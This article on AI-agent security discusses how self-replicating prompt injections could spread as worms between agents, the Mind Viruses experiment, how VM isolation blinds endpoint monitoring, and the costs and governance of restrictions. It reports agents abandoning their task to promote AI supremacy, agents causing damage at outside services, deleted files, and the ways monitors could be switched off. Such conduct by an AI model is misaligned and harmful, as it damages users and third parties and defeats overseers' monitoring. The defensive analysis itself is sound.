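| Network allowlist | Blocks connections to the attacker's own server | Spreading through approved mail and document services |
| Cap on new recipients per day | Lowers the number of agents reached | Slower spread, or spread through shared documents |
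| User approval for each message | Stops the messages that users refuse | Spread through users who approve without reading |
| No sending or sharing after reading strangers' text | Breaks the chain | Damage to the first user's own files |

The last limit is the most effective, but it also prevents an assistant from answering email. Rebuilding the sandbox after each task would help less than usual. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* points out that a worm could remain in a user's email archive and take effect again whenever the agent summarizes old messages.

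### How strong is the evidence for a worm?

Green says OpenAI's alignment researchers have shown that models will pass on self-replicating injections, but that nobody had yet seen one in the wild. In March, Lemmer-Webber (2026) had already predicted one in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, after an attack on the coding assistant Cline. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the attack began with a prompt injection and ended with OpenClaw, a personal agent, installed with full access on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. One agent's mistake had led to another agent being installed, but Lemmer-Webber did not consider the attack quite a worm.

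Individual personal agents are vulnerable. *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that researchers found a chain of flaws in Muse that could expose a user's private chats through a single malicious web page. Such an attack gives a worm its first victim, but the worm still has to spread to others.

An experiment published a month before Green's post suggests that spreading is possible but unreliable. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ideas could pass between agents through ordinary conversation. The researchers put six agents on a shared coding project and told one of them to promote a belief, such as concern for whales or the supremacy of AI over humans. That agent could only send messages, while the other five could also write code and keep a memory file. The researchers counted an agent as infected if it ended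 up clearly advocating the belief in its memory file.

The harmless beliefs spread in most of the models tested. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, and in one example the agents abandoned their coding task to pursue it. It did not spread among agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Spreading a belief was also much harder when the first agent could contact only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune.

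Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". Their results weaken the case for an imminent worm, since a warning takes almost no effort to add. But a warning works by influencing the model, and an attacker can look for wording that gets around it. The researchers expect larger groups of more capable agents to strain such protections more.

The OpenAI incident doesn't show how easily a worm would spread among personal agents, although Green is probably right that they have all the ingredients for one. OpenAI's agents ran without the safeguards of a finished product. They were also working on similar problems, so a note from another agent was often useful to them, whereas a personal assistant gains nothing for its user by forwarding a stranger's text.

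### Tasks that fail, slow down or take more setup

Every restriction that prevents harm can also prevent useful work, and there are few public measurements of how much. Among the systems that fit permissions to each task, AgenTRIM nearly doubled the time and cost of running an agent, and PAuth often had to stop and prompt the user. These results come from benchmarks and may be quite different in ordinary office work. The Frontier Model Forum says the field still lacks standard tests of how reliably agents perform sensitive tasks.

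The delay depends partly on the kind of isolation. Anthropic says the operating system's own sandbox adds little delay, whereas a container has to start up and a virtual machine has to boot fully. Checking what tools return before the model reads it also takes time. Anthropic accepts that delay because once an injection has led an agent to steal data, the log may contain only a successful, authorized request.

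A restriction can also stop an agent from repairing damage that the restriction failed to prevent. Willison describes an example from Johann Rehberger's attack on Claude Code's auto mode. In a few runs, Claude detected that it had started a malicious program and tried to stop it. Auto mode had classified starting the program as safe, but it blocked the command to stop it as dangerous.

Setting the limits also takes work, and shortcuts can leave gaps. The developers of the assistant that IBM tested based its list of permitted commands on those it often used in benchmark tests. The list suited the assistant's work, but Eykholt and colleagues found that some permitted commands could start other programs that the developers had meant to exclude. A more careful list would have taken longer to write and might have blocked commands the assistant needed. Writing policies for individual tasks adds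 more work and more chances for error.

### Activity that security software can't see

Isolation can hide an agent from the people responsible for monitoring it. Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to alert the security team to suspicious behavior, such as a program suddenly opening thousands of files.

When companies evaluated Claude Cowork, their security teams asked why their endpoint detection and response (EDR) software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Anthropic explains that the virtual machine that keeps Claude's code in also keeps the EDR software out. The EDR software detects only one large program, so it can't distinguish code that formats a spreadsheet from code that copies every contract in the folder.

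Anthropic's remedy is a log of events that administrators can retrieve afterward, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring. A log would help a company work out what had happened to 48,000 deleted files, but it would not stop a deletion that took 103 seconds. A company could also run monitoring software inside the virtual machine, but an agent that took full control of the machine could presumably switch the software off. Network traffic and changes to shared folders are still visible from outside the machine, and an agent can't easily tamper with a monitor on the host.

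Better visibility into an assistant's work can reduce users' privacy, because a complete record includes the private messages the assistant read. The Frontier Model Forum considers it an open problem to monitor long, complex work without compromising that privacy.

Even complete monitoring may miss an agent's misuse of its permissions. The team behind the bug-fixing assistant relied on the logging and monitoring in its existing cloud system, which it had used for ordinary applications. Eykholt and colleagues argue that an agent poses a different kind of risk, closer to that of an insider who can write and run new programs, because text from outsiders can influence what it does next.

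### Why organizations grant broad access anyway

An agent becomes more useful as it gains access. Tech Brew (2026) observes that users give Moltbot, an earlier name for OpenClaw, all of their files because the point of such an agent is to automate their lives. For example, an assistant that can read a user's calendar but not their email will miss an email rescheduling a meeting.

Agents also often have broad access unless someone restricts it. Sophos, a security company, says sandboxing is off by default in most harnesses. TechTalks' *How prompt injection broke Nvidia's sandboxed OpenClaw agent* reports that most coding agents have no sandbox and run with the user's permissions.

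A manager also sees the tasks a restriction blocks every week, but may never see the loss it helps prevent. Suppose a company's agents attempt 1,000 tasks a week and a restriction blocks 5% of them. If an employee whose time costs $60 an hour spends ten minutes on each blocked task, the restriction costs $500 a week, or $26,000 a year. If it also lowers the yearly chance of a $1 million loss from 2% to 1%, it saves an expected $10,000 a year. A manager who compared these invented figures would remove the restriction.

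The restriction becomes well worth having if the same failure would cost customers and other companies a further $4 million, because it then prevents $50,000 of expected harm a year. But the company saves only its own $10,000 unless the others can make it pay for their losses. OpenAI's agents did much of their damage at Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI configured its package service.

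Competition adds to the pressure. Anthropic argues that as agents take on work that once needed a person or a team, the losses from not using them become large enough to favor adoption, as long as companies can make the products safe. A business whose rivals use agents freely has to consider what it loses by waiting. Companies that sell agents face similar pressure, because a customer trying two products will notice which one finishes the job but not which one would have resisted an attack.

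But restrictions sometimes make wider use possible. Anthropic points out that a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database much more widely than one that can change live data.

### Who should decide, and how strictly?

The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility among model developers, organizations that deploy agents, suppliers of tools and harnesses, the outside services that agents contact, and users. It assigns sandboxing and least privilege mainly to the deploying organizations. Users decide how much to trust an agent with, and the Forum wants them to understand the risks and be able to grant and withdraw permissions. It accepts that skilled users may reasonably take more risk than others.

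Anthropic gives users a smaller role where they lack the knowledge to judge, and wants administrators to set an always-on boundary for products such as Claude Cowork. This seems the better rule for limits that protect other people, because a user who accepts a risk to shared files or customer records does so on someone else's behalf.

The Frontier Model Forum considers temporary permissions promising, especially for riskier uses. An agent would receive a permission only when a task needed it and lose it immediately afterward. Some products already offer one-time access to sensitive information, or a "logged out" mode in which the agent browses without the user's credentials. Temporary permissions are harder to use for recurring work. If an assistant updates a calendar every morning from new mail, the user must either approve the same access each day or let software grant it automatically.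 An automatic grant would still protect the mailbox for the rest of the day, but not from a malicious message that the assistant reads during the update.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). An agent that followed the draft would have stopped when Irregular's wiki denied it access to a document. Customers would see more unfinished tasks, and the rule would not have protected Baude's notes, because Claude could delete them without working around any restriction. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

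Most government guidance is advisory. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its foreign partners, for example, doesn't require companies to avoid giving agents broad access. The Frontier Model Forum says established standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), including its Cybersecurity Framework and its catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, still apply to the systems that agents run on. It also says existing frameworks were not designed for the new problems that agents create, such as an agent acting outside its intended scope after an injection or a series of small errors.

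US federal agencies have to apply SP 800-53, which includes least privilege among its controls, to their own information systems. Most private companies can choose whether to follow it, unless a contract requires them to. The Forum's brief is voluntary even for its members, and Microsoft wrote its draft code only for its own models. For an employee using an agent at work, the strictest rule is likely to be a setting that the employer's administrator has locked.
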